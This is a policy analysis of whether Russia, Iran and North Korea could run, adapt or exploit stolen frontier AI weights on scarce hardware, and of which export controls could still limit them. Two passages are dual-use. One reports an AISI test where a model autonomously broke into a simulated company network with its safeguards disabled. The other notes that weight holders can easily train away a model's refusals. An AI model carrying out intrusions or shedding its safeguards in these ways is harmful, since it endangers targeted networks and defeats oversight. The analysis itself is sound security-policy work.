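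Hyperstack's servers communicated over ordinary Ethernet, and inside each server Nvidia's fast direct links joined the cards only in pairs. Hyperstack mentions other causes of the low speed, including software that had to convert the 4-bit parameters for an older chip. For comparison, it cites 111 tokens a second on eight of Nvidia's GB300s. Those eight have about the same combined memory bandwidth as the 32 H100s, so the nineteenfold difference in speed must come mainly from faster links and better support for 4-bit numbers.

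The H200 results support the same conclusion. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, but SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per accelerator at 50 tokens a second per user, 13 times the H100's result. DeepSeek R1 takes up about 685 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, slightly too much for one eight-H100 server, so the H100s had to communicate between servers. The model fits easily on one H200 server. In the highest-output setups, where speed for each user matters less, the H200's output is only about twice the H100's.

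Inside a good server, each accelerator can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the others, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. The network cards between servers carry 400 gigabits a second, about a ninth as much, counting both directions. The Dell servers that Shreya sold have the fast internal links. A buyer combining several of them also needs fast network cards and switches, and no public record shows whether Shreya's customers got enough.

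Engineers can reduce the traffic between servers by giving each server a set of complete, consecutive layers, so that a token crosses the network only when it moves to the next server's layers. Lambda, another cloud company, divides Kimi K3 between two servers this way, though it still requires a fast network. Hyperstack didn't use the method because it considered it unsupported for this model. Its very low speed was therefore partly avoidable and partly due to poor links, and a more experienced team could probably do much better on the same hardware.

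Old gaming cards would be harder to use. Holding Kimi K3 would take 196 cards with 8 gigabytes each, or about 250 to leave room for conversations. If they were RTX 2070s, probably the card in the North Korean papers, they would have more combined memory bandwidth than Hyperstack's 32 H100s. But an ordinary computer holds only a few such cards, so the model would have to be spread over 60 to 100 computers. A single layer takes about 17 gigabytes, which is too big for two cards.

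Each token would then pass through all of those computers in turn. Each handover sends only about 14 kilobytes but adds a delay, and with only one conversation, nearly all the computers sit idle at any moment. Running more conversations at once would keep them busy, but 8-gigabyte cards have little memory left for that. With excellent software, the system might write a few tokens a second, and one broken computer would stop it. The same cards would be far more useful running separate copies of a small model that fits on a single card.

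### How much depends on the guessed size

The conclusion that Russia could hold at least one copy doesn't depend on the exact size of the model. At one byte per parameter, and with room for conversations, Shreya's 1,111 servers could hold a model of up to about 555 trillion parameters. Just 77 servers could hold one of 38 trillion, four times the disputed estimate for GPT-5.5. The number of servers matters less than whether they are close enough together to be linked.

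The number of copies is much less certain, because it is inversely proportional to the model's size, which Li's method can misestimate by a factor of three in either direction. The estimate of 277 copies could therefore be anywhere from about 90 to 830. The format of the stolen file can change the figure by another factor of two.

The number of simultaneous users is even less certain, because it depends on the model's active parameters as well as its total. Li's knowledge tests track a sparse model's total size better than its active size, so they are little help in estimating how fast a closed model would run. A thief would find both parameter counts in the stolen files, but outsiders would still have to guess what the thief could do with the model.

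## What would scarce hardware still prevent after a theft?

Scarce hardware would do little to stop Russia or Iran from using a stolen frontier model to break into chosen networks. It would keep Russia, Iran and North Korea from doing large-scale AI research, and probably from offering the model to a whole population. It would partly limit intelligence work and further training, much more for Iran and North Korea than for Russia.

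### Does theft defeat chip controls?

Developers pay for most of a model before anyone uses it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief gets the trained model without paying for the computing, the data or the failed attempts. The report argues that the thief then needs only computing power for inference, which it puts at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the stolen file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

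Both works are about protecting models, but the argument that theft makes chip controls largely moot starts from the same facts. If the controls mainly make training harder, they do little to stop a thief who doesn't have to train. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which appeared within weeks of the first US AI chip controls on China, says such controls may restrict pre-training, the long first phase of training, but not necessarily inference or small adaptations once someone has the weights.

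RAND's price per token is realistic for a company that keeps large, well-connected clusters busy with thousands of customers. A thief with a few poorly connected servers would pay much more per token. Hyperstack's four servers, which ran Kimi K3 at 5.8 tokens a second for one user, would cost $96 an hour at $3 per H100. That is about $4.60 per thousand tokens, or 920 times RAND's figure. A 2,000-word analysis would still cost only about $12, a negligible sum for an intelligence service, so the price would matter only if the thief wanted a great many tokens.

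In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025), Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing power, argues that quantity is what counts. He compares accelerators to production lines. A company with few lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many or test many new designs. If AI systems do the work of remote employees, how many of them a country can run depends on its computing power. Heim was writing about China, which trains its own models, but the argument applies equally to a state that stole one.

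The philosopher Toby Ord adds that newer models need more computing for each answer because they reason at length first. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing pre-training and instead use a hundred times more computing for inference. The same accelerators could then handle only 1 percent as many tasks, and a thief who used the model widely would pay far more to run it than its developer had paid to train it. This scenario has come true only in part, because models reason much longer than they did in 2024 but developers have also kept building bigger training clusters, such as Colossus 2.

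Ord also gives a rule of thumb that ten times more inference improves results about as much as five times more pre-training. By that rule, a thief who can run only a tenth of the usual inference would get results like those of a model pre-trained with a fifth of the computing power. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation with the historian Chris Miller, Heim agreed that longer reasoning strengthens the case for export controls.

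However, a thief can ration reasoning. Ord notes that a user can apply a thousand times the normal amount to one hard problem and the normal amount to everything else. Scarce hardware therefore limits the number of hard problems a state can work on at once more than their difficulty. How much this matters depends on what the state wants the model for.

### Breaking into chosen networks

Targeted hacking needs the least hardware. The best evidence is a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built the network over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

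OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

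The test conditions favored the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a customer using the public version could break into a real company. A thief would face about as few safeguards as AISI did, because the developer can't monitor a stolen copy or block its user. The absence of defenders is a more serious caveat, since a real security team might well notice the intruder within 15 hours and shut off its access.

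The $168 is the cost of using the model on OpenAI's servers, which handle many customers at once. If GPT-6.2 Astra is about the size of Kimi K3, a thief could run it on four rented servers with eight H100s each. Using all four for a single 15.4-hour attack would cost about $1,500, nine times the median in the test. A model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each would need 20 servers, and the same attack would cost about $7,400.

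Slow hardware would delay such an attack more than prevent it. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 50 tokens a second throughout the median run, it produced about 2.8 million tokens. Hyperstack's servers would take five and a half days to write that many for one user. The delay would give defenders more time to notice the attack, but human hackers often spend weeks inside a network.

One copy working on one target at a time could make about 570 attempts a year, at 15.4 hours each. That is plenty for an agency with a list of specific ministries, banks or power companies. Searching all widely used software for unknown flaws would take many more copies.

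Russia has enough hardware for this even on the lowest estimate. Iran could hold a copy of Kimi K3 on two servers with eight H200s each, and Amirkabir University may have that many. North Korea's known graphics cards aren't suitable, so it would have to rent or smuggle in about four servers.

### Intelligence and weapons work

Spies collect much more text and audio than they can read or listen to. A model can translate it, summarize it and pick out what an analyst should see. The North Korean hackers who ran small models on their own server apparently wanted them for searching stolen files.

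One copy can do a lot of this kind of work, because accelerators process existing text much faster than they write new text. DeepSeek's published figures imply that one server devoted to input handled about 6.4 billion tokens a day, though some of this was repeated text that the server could skip. Even at a tenth of DeepSeek's efficiency, a four-server copy of the larger Kimi K3 could process about 900 million tokens a day, or 1.8 million pages at 500 tokens a page.

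Weapons work needs more computing power per user. An engineer designing missile guidance software or checking a drone's aerodynamics would want an AI agent that reasons for hours and keeps a lot of code and notes in memory. According to Ord, long reasoning helps most with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as programming and mathematics, and much weapons engineering is of this kind.

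The earlier estimates for Shreya's servers imply that Iran's 360 to 900 accelerators could support between 45 and 800 such agents at a time, if the model were the size of Kimi K3. Even 45 could be valuable to a missile program, because a few good engineers can make a big difference. But 800 would be too few to give every military laboratory, university and factory its own agent.

Computing hardware may not be the main limit on engineering. A stolen model could suggest a better rocket nozzle, but Iran would still have to machine it from the right alloy and test it. Scarce computing power would still disrupt engineering more than intelligence work, because an engineer loses working time waiting for an AI agent's next step, while intelligence officers can queue their documents overnight.

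### A service for a whole country

Heim's argument is most convincing at the scale of a whole economy. Suppose that 30 million Russians, about a fifth of the population, each asked a stolen model ten questions a day and got answers of 500 tokens at 20 tokens a second. On average, about 87,000 conversations would be in progress. If peak demand were double the average, there would be about 174,000, slightly more than the 160,000 that all of Shreya's servers could handle at most when running a model like Kimi K3 at DeepSeek's efficiency.

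Reasoning greatly increases the capacity needed. If it took up four-fifths of the tokens, as in Hyperstack's one-sentence test, the service would need capacity for almost 900,000 conversations at its busiest times. Russia's present stock of accelerators could not provide that, and the service would leave none for the army, the banks or the developers of Russia's own models.

A thief can get around part of this limit through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. The smaller model is less capable but can serve many more people on the same machines. The time needed to generate the training examples depends heavily on the thief's skill. Generating 10 billion tokens of examples with 100 of Shreya's servers would take about five hours at DeepSeek's efficiency, adjusted for Kimi K3's size, but eleven months at Hyperstack's.

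A public service would also expose the theft, because the developer could query the model and compare its answers and behavior with those of the original. Russia would take that risk for a fairly small benefit, since its cloud companies already offer good open-weight models. North Korea would have little reason to offer a public service, because few of its people can get online and the state controls what they read.

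### Training the stolen model further

The kind of further training that needs the least computing power leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small set of new ones, often under 1 percent of the total. It takes only somewhat more memory than running the model, so scarce hardware would hardly hinder it. A state could use it to teach the model military vocabulary or the style of a ministry's reports, or to weaken its habit of refusing certain requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with access to a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse.

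Changing all the weights takes far more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its latest correction and several running records that steady the process. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 44,800 gigabytes, or 70 servers with eight H100s each. Iran's whole stock might just be enough. The servers would also need fast links between them because they constantly exchange corrections.

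The amount of calculation is roughly:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on a trillion more tokens would take about 620 billion trillion operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in a well-run cluster. At that rate, a thousand H100s would finish in 18 days. Russia could therefore do a good deal of further training if it had a thousand well-linked H100s in one place, but the public record doesn't show that it has such a cluster.

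Much recent training also consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the trainers adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Heim told ChinaTalk that training and deployment will become harder to tell apart for this sort of reason. A state that can run only a few copies of a model can collect only a few attempts a day, which also limits how fast it can improve the model.

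Training a successor from scratch is much harder. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for three months to train one. Russia's entire stock, on the middle estimate, would take about 20 months to do the same work if it were all in one perfectly efficient cluster. Nine hundred H100s in Iran would take almost 28 years.

The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* goes further and says Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but cannot train models from scratch. That is a fair description of frontier models but too strong for smaller ones. By the formula above, a thousand H100s could train a model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about five weeks.

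### Large-scale AI research

AI research needs the most hardware because most experiments fail. Researchers try thousands of changes on smaller models before choosing which to use in the next large one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 118 times as much computing power as all of Russia, based on the middle estimate for Russia.

A stolen model could do some of the researchers' work, but it couldn't replace the machines on which they test ideas. In the model used in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, having a thousand times as many top-quality researchers makes progress only 25 times faster if computing power stays the same. In the group's scenario for the next few years, China steals finished weights and research secrets from American companies but never fully closes the gap. The scenario gives China about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips, whereas Russia has about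 0.1 percent.

These are forecasts, and China's actual progress is less comforting for supporters of chip controls. Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones, yet their best open-weight models are only months behind the closed frontier. Heim's explanation is that a country with limited computing power can still concentrate enough of it on a few important projects. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China had 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, so it has far more to concentrate than Russia.

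Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. The company benefits from controls on its Chinese competitors, but spending across the industry supports its claim. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI spends six times as much on computing as on staff.

### What the three states do with free weights

Open-weight models are a natural experiment in how much weights and hardware each matter, because they already give Russia, Iran and North Korea capable weights that they didn't train. If weights were all that mattered, these countries would be using AI about as widely as China does, whereas they would get little use from the free models if hardware decided everything.

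Russian companies have built language models by adapting Chinese ones. T-Bank, one of the country's largest private banks, released its own family of models in late 2024, according to The Russia Program. The bank started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and trained it further on Russian web pages, books, code and its own data. The successor to those models uses Qwen 3. T-Bank says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program adds that some Yandex and Sberbank models are reportedly adaptations of Chinese ones too, though it gives less detail.

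Usage on Russian cloud platforms shows the same dependence. Yandex's own models accounted for 54 percent of the tokens on its AI Studio platform in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*. The Chinese model families Qwen and DeepSeek had 21.2 and 13.5 percent, together more than a third, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had 7.5 percent. If some of Yandex's models also have Chinese origins, the Chinese share is higher.

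On the platform of the mobile operator MTS, Chinese models were used 11 times as much in those six months as in the whole of 2025. Total use at Cloud.ru, formerly part of Sberbank's group, grew 18-fold in less than eight months. Russia's stock of accelerators can't have grown nearly that fast. The platforms probably started from very low levels of use and had idle machines, so a shortage of hardware had not yet stopped them from serving more business customers.

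Moonshot's Kimi was the third most popular Chinese model at MTS, a Russian company. Recent versions of Kimi have a trillion parameters or more. If MTS runs one of them on its own servers, it already operates a model on the scale of a stolen frontier model, which would be better evidence of Russia's ability to run one than any calculation from imports.

Much less is known about Iran and North Korea than about Russia. The models they are known to run appear to be small, and neither country has shown that it runs one the size of Kimi K3, although anyone can download that model's weights. A lack of hardware is the simplest explanation, but their agencies could also be running such a model in secret.

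Russia's experience supports both sides of the debate. Russian companies have avoided most of the cost of training and now use foreign models across the economy, but they have not built a frontier model of their own from them. A thief would probably do worse, because it would lack the outside help that open-weight models get.

### How much theft adds

Stealing a model helps only to the extent that it outperforms models that are free to download. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models also cost less to use. An attack run of 100 million tokens on an older AISI network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

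*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage. That seems right for a state that would otherwise have to develop the model itself, but a state that can download a Chinese model four to seven months behind the frontier gains only months.

A few months can still matter when progress is fast. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest network, but its successor solved it in every completed run. The security company Irregular tested the same two models on other tasks and found a smaller but still large jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17 to 39 percent, though neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. AISI cautions that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the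 large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onward.

A thief may also get a longer lead by stealing a model before its release. *Certified Safe* points out that a trained model can be stolen before anyone uses it. If a developer tests a model for three months before release, a thief who steals it on the first day of testing has a lead three months longer than the public comparison suggests.

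Stolen weights would be much more valuable if the supply of free ones stopped. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that China could restrict its companies' future models, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Russian companies could keep the versions they had downloaded but wouldn't get better ones. A theft would then give Russia a new model that it lacks the hardware to train itself.

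### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen model keeps its abilities, but its advantage shrinks as others improve. Ord, using Epoch AI's estimates, says the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that would cost $200 million to train when stolen would save the thief only $50 million after one year and $12.5 million after two.

A separate RAND study found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Cheaper hardware could account for the rest of Ord's figure, so the two estimates are fairly consistent.

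The advantage over free models disappears sooner. With free models four to seven months behind, a thief who needs two months to copy the weights and get them running would be ahead for only two to five months. A thief without the developer's software might still be doing the engineering work when free models catch up.

A stolen model's hacking ability loses value especially fast because defenders get better tools as well. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model stolen a year ago could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest model can. Defenders with the newest model could find and fix many of the flaws the stolen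 one could exploit. Its translation ability loses value much more slowly, and a good design for a missile part doesn't get worse because a newer model could improve it.

Scarce hardware would prevent the thief from solving the problem by training a successor. Russia could keep the stolen model useful for longer by adding recent documents and new skills, but a full training run on the scale described above would occupy all of Russia's hardware for about 20 months. By then, free models would probably have overtaken both the stolen copy and its successor.

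The thief could instead steal again. Running the new model would take no extra hardware unless it is larger than the first, and a state that has broken into a developer once may have learned how to do it again. Chip controls can't prevent another theft, so how long the thief stays near the frontier depends mostly on the developers' security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, but the theft of a system as capable as a human expert would matter a great deal. Anyone can now download a better model than GPT-4, which supports his first claim. His second claim depends partly on hardware, because a model that can do a researcher's work would help a thief most if the thief could run many copies of it and many experiments. Russia, Iran and North Korea could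 do neither on anything like the developer's scale.

The following table assumes a stolen model about the size of Kimi K3 and uses the hardware estimates given earlier. Confidence is lowest for North Korea because its known hardware could not run such a model, so every positive entry depends on servers it would have to rent or smuggle in.

| Use | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted cyber operations | Yes; high confidence | Yes; medium confidence | Probably, with a few rented or smuggled servers; low confidence |
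| Intelligence and weapons work | Yes, in many agencies at once; high confidence | Yes, for tens to hundreds of users; medium confidence | For a few users; low confidence |
| National public service | Only for a small part of the population, or with a smaller model; medium confidence | No; medium confidence | No; high confidence |
| Further training | Adaptation yes, a competitive successor no; medium confidence | Small adaptations only; medium confidence | Small adaptations at most; low confidence |
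| Large-scale AI research | No; high confidence | No; high confidence | No; high confidence |

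## Which measures could still tighten the denial?

Governments could still make it harder for Russia, Iran and North Korea to import or rent accelerators, but they can do little about machines that have already arrived. The threat of more sanctions would probably not deter any of the three from stealing a model. Companies and banks in third countries have much more to lose from sanctions, so most of the useful measures target them.

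### What is left to threaten

Sanctions deter a theft only if the thief expects to be worse off stealing than not stealing. None of the three states can lawfully buy an H100 today, so a new ban on H100s would not make them worse off. American sanctions on the officers who carried out the theft and on their agency would add little, because the main Russian, Iranian and North Korean intelligence services have been on American sanctions lists for years and their officers rarely keep money where the Treasury can freeze it.

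Russia does have other trade to lose. It sells large amounts of oil to India and China, and Western governments could penalize the buyers. But they already use that pressure over the war in Ukraine, and Russia has kept fighting. The prospect of sanctions relief may work better. If Western governments were offering to lift sanctions on Russia as part of a peace settlement, or on Iran in return for nuclear limits, they could withdraw the offer after a theft. North Korea looks harder to influence. It is under the heaviest sanctions of the three, yet in October 2026 it stole about three times as much from Binance as it had stolen in cryptocurrency in all of 2025.

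A thief may also expect to escape blame. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may discover the theft late or never. A government that knows who did it may not want to reveal how it found out.

Tighter controls after a theft could still limit how many copies of the model the thief runs. But a state that plans a theft can get its first few servers beforehand, so controls that come afterwards can only keep it from adding more. The remaining measures also differ in which machines they affect:

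| Measure | New imports | Rented machines abroad | Machines already delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on intermediaries and banks | Fewer sellers, higher prices | Harder to pay a provider | Spare parts cost more |
| Checks by makers and distributors | Can stop large orders | No effect | No effect |
| Location checks | Can reveal a diversion and stop the next order | Show where a chip is, but not who uses it | No effect if the owner refuses |
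| Customer checks by cloud providers | No effect | Can stop large rentals | No effect |
| Pressure on Chinese suppliers | Fewer Chinese accelerators | Little effect | Little effect |
| Denial of parts, updates and repair | Complex systems become less attractive | No effect | Slow loss of capacity |

### Intermediaries and their banks

A trader on an American sanctions list loses access to dollars and to most Western suppliers. Secondary sanctions go further by threatening the trader's bank. A bank that loses its accounts with American banks cannot make dollar payments for any customer, so banks have good reason to drop a trader who brings in a few million dollars. An executive order of December 2023 gave the Treasury the power to impose these sanctions on foreign banks that serve Russia's military industry. During 2024, Russian importers complained that Chinese banks were delaying or refusing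 their payments.

Sanctioning traders one at a time works less well. Most of the sellers Yle found appear in the records only once, so sanctions often hit a company that has already finished its business. The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* traced the Chinese companies whose chips reached Ruselectronics, a Russian state-owned military electronics group. Half of those companies were not under American sanctions in early 2025. The reporters also posed as an employee of a Russian arms maker and asked two dozen Russian dealers for American chips, and ten said they could deliver.

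The dealers were offering cheap missile and radio components, which are much easier to move than AI servers. According to The Kyiv Independent, leaked emails from the first months of the war show that workarounds made chips about 40 percent more expensive for Russian importers. The same markup would add about $104,000 to the price of one of Shreya's servers, which a state could easily pay.

Erlend Bjortvedt, who runs a Norwegian consultancy on sanctions evasion, told the newspaper that governments should deter third parties through "forceful secondary sanctions of foreign banks". Such sanctions should work better for servers than for small components. A hundred servers at Shreya's price cost $26 million, and a bank will notice a payment of that size from a small trading company. But Shreya made its sales between April and August 2024, months after the executive order, so the threat alone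 did not stop the largest known shipment.

The main objection is that carrying out the threat against a large bank would hurt Washington's own interests. Cutting a major Indian or Chinese bank off from the dollar would disrupt lawful trade worth far more than any shipment of servers, and bankers know this. Smaller banks with no dollar business can also take over the payments in rupees or yuan. North Korea can pay a supplier directly in stolen cryptocurrency, though the supplier will eventually want money that a bank accepts.

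### What makers and distributors can check

Before shipping a server, a maker or distributor can ask who owns the buyer, where the machines will go, who will use them and how the buyer can afford them, and it can visit the site after delivery. Such checks have stopped large orders. Prosecutors say that one company's compliance controls blocked the $170 million order for 750 servers in the American smuggling case mentioned earlier, according to Gerut. The defendants then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

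The checks worked much less well with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating over chips that may have gone to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, relays reporting that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it still went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, puts its imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion.

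Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. He said the staff there seemed not to want the inspectors "to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from Nvidia's other customers, and a chipmaker can't easily stop such resales.

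Small sales are even harder to control. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one eight-accelerator server. A distributor has little reason to send an inspector for one server, but a few such shipments would be enough to run a stolen model.

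Companies that profit from a sale also have a reason not to examine it too closely. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the Megaspeed affair illustrates the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. The Commerce Department took back some of that work in November. Its rule on remote access also requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The five countries do not include Turkey, the Emirates or India, from which Shreya shipped its servers.

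Stricter checks also delay honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a branch in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He still supported the rules if they get the products to the right people.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether an exported accelerator has left its approved destination. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose the mechanism, and the options include inspections, written assurances from companies and location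 signals from the chips, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law on 5 December 2026, but had not yet done so. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July it was due to join two other chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Banks' *Tech*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the defense package on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). McGuire expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. If the Chip Security Act is one of them, its requirement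 could start as late as December 2027.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Still, Foster's account is easier to believe than the association's, because Nvidia already offers free software that does part of the tracking.

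The bill's flexibility may be a bigger weakness. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that the department could settle for "periodic" inspections, which would give an owner time to move or replace machines before each visit. Unannounced visits would be much harder to evade.

A location signal would probably have limited Shreya's sales without preventing them. If Dell had expected each server to report from India, a missing report would have been a warning even if the server stayed offline in Moscow. If Shreya shipped its 1,111 servers at an even pace over five months, and Dell had taken two months to notice the missing reports and stop supplying the buyer, about 440 servers would have reached Russia and about 670 would not.

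### Can Nvidia find and block chips in Russia?

In July 2026 bne IntelliNews reported, without giving a source, that Nvidia can now tell from network delay which country a chip is in, and can block chips used in Russia. The location claim has some basis, but Nvidia's documents contradict the claim about blocking.

Measuring distance by delay relies on the fact that data can't travel faster than light. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

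maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 kilometers per millisecond ÷ 2

If a server in Mumbai gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Moscow is about 5,000 kilometers from Mumbai, so a reply from there takes at least 50 milliseconds, and the chip's owner can't shorten that time. But a slow reply doesn't prove the chip is in Russia, because a congested line in India can cause the same delay. The method is therefore useful for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but it is poor at finding one that has disappeared.

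The reply also has to come from the chip itself. Otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Mumbai to answer for a server in Moscow. Attestation, the kind of signed proof that confidential computing uses, prevents this.

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The owner installs a small program on each server that sends measurements such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's technical description, the program only reads data and makes no changes to the machine. The service monitors H100s and H200s but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An H100 owner could therefore send false reports much more easily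 than an owner of the newer chips.

An owner can refuse the tool by not installing it, and Nvidia's announcement described the service as "opt-in" and "customer-installed". On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it a requirement for non-American neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators. A provider that refuses risks its standing with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that providers in Southeast Asia have to join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. A Russian bank that bought its servers through three intermediaries has no partner status to lose, so the requirement gives it no reason to install the tool.

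The tool covered just over 100,000 accelerators at the end of November. Even if each had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, they would amount to less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power at the start of the year. Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Nvidia says that neither it nor anyone else can disable its chips remotely, in a statement quoted by Wccftech. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* adds that its chips should not have such a feature. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, since foreign customers would avoid a chip that an American company could turn off. But it publishes the monitoring program's code, so outsiders can check what it says about that program. The growth of Russian cloud companies' GPU business in 2026 also gives no sign that anyone is shutting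 down their chips. The reported blocking may have been a refusal of downloads or accounts to users in Russia, which a software company can impose and a user can often get around.

Manufacturers could build future chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new license. This is the only technical measure that could disable a smuggled accelerator after delivery. However, hackers or a software fault could also trigger the shutdown in legally owned machines. Nvidia says its chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a sudden shutdown could kill people. A license system also wouldn't disable the H100s Russia already has, because they weren't designed for one.

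### Stricter checks on cloud customers

Location checks don't prevent renting, since a rented chip stays where it should be. Providers would have to find out who is using it. The November rule requires this only above about 758 H100s, enough to run about 23 copies of a model like Kimi K3 in Hyperstack's setup, which uses 32 H100s per copy. Commerce could lower the limit to 32 H100s, so that a customer would need a license to rent enough hardware for even one copy.

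At that level, providers would have to investigate thousands of ordinary start-ups. A front company with real directors and a plausible business might still pass, and a customer could split its rental among several providers. A better compromise might be to verify the owners of every customer who rents more than a few servers and require a license only for larger amounts. Nvidia, the industry's largest supplier, says it supports legislation to give the November rule a firmer legal basis, so it seems unlikely to oppose the basic idea.

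### Pressure on Chinese suppliers

Washington has already used its main export controls against Huawei, the most likely source of Chinese accelerators for Russia. It put the company on the Entity List in 2019 and later cut it off from TSMC. For now, Huawei's limited production does more to keep its chips out of Russia than the threat of further penalties does.

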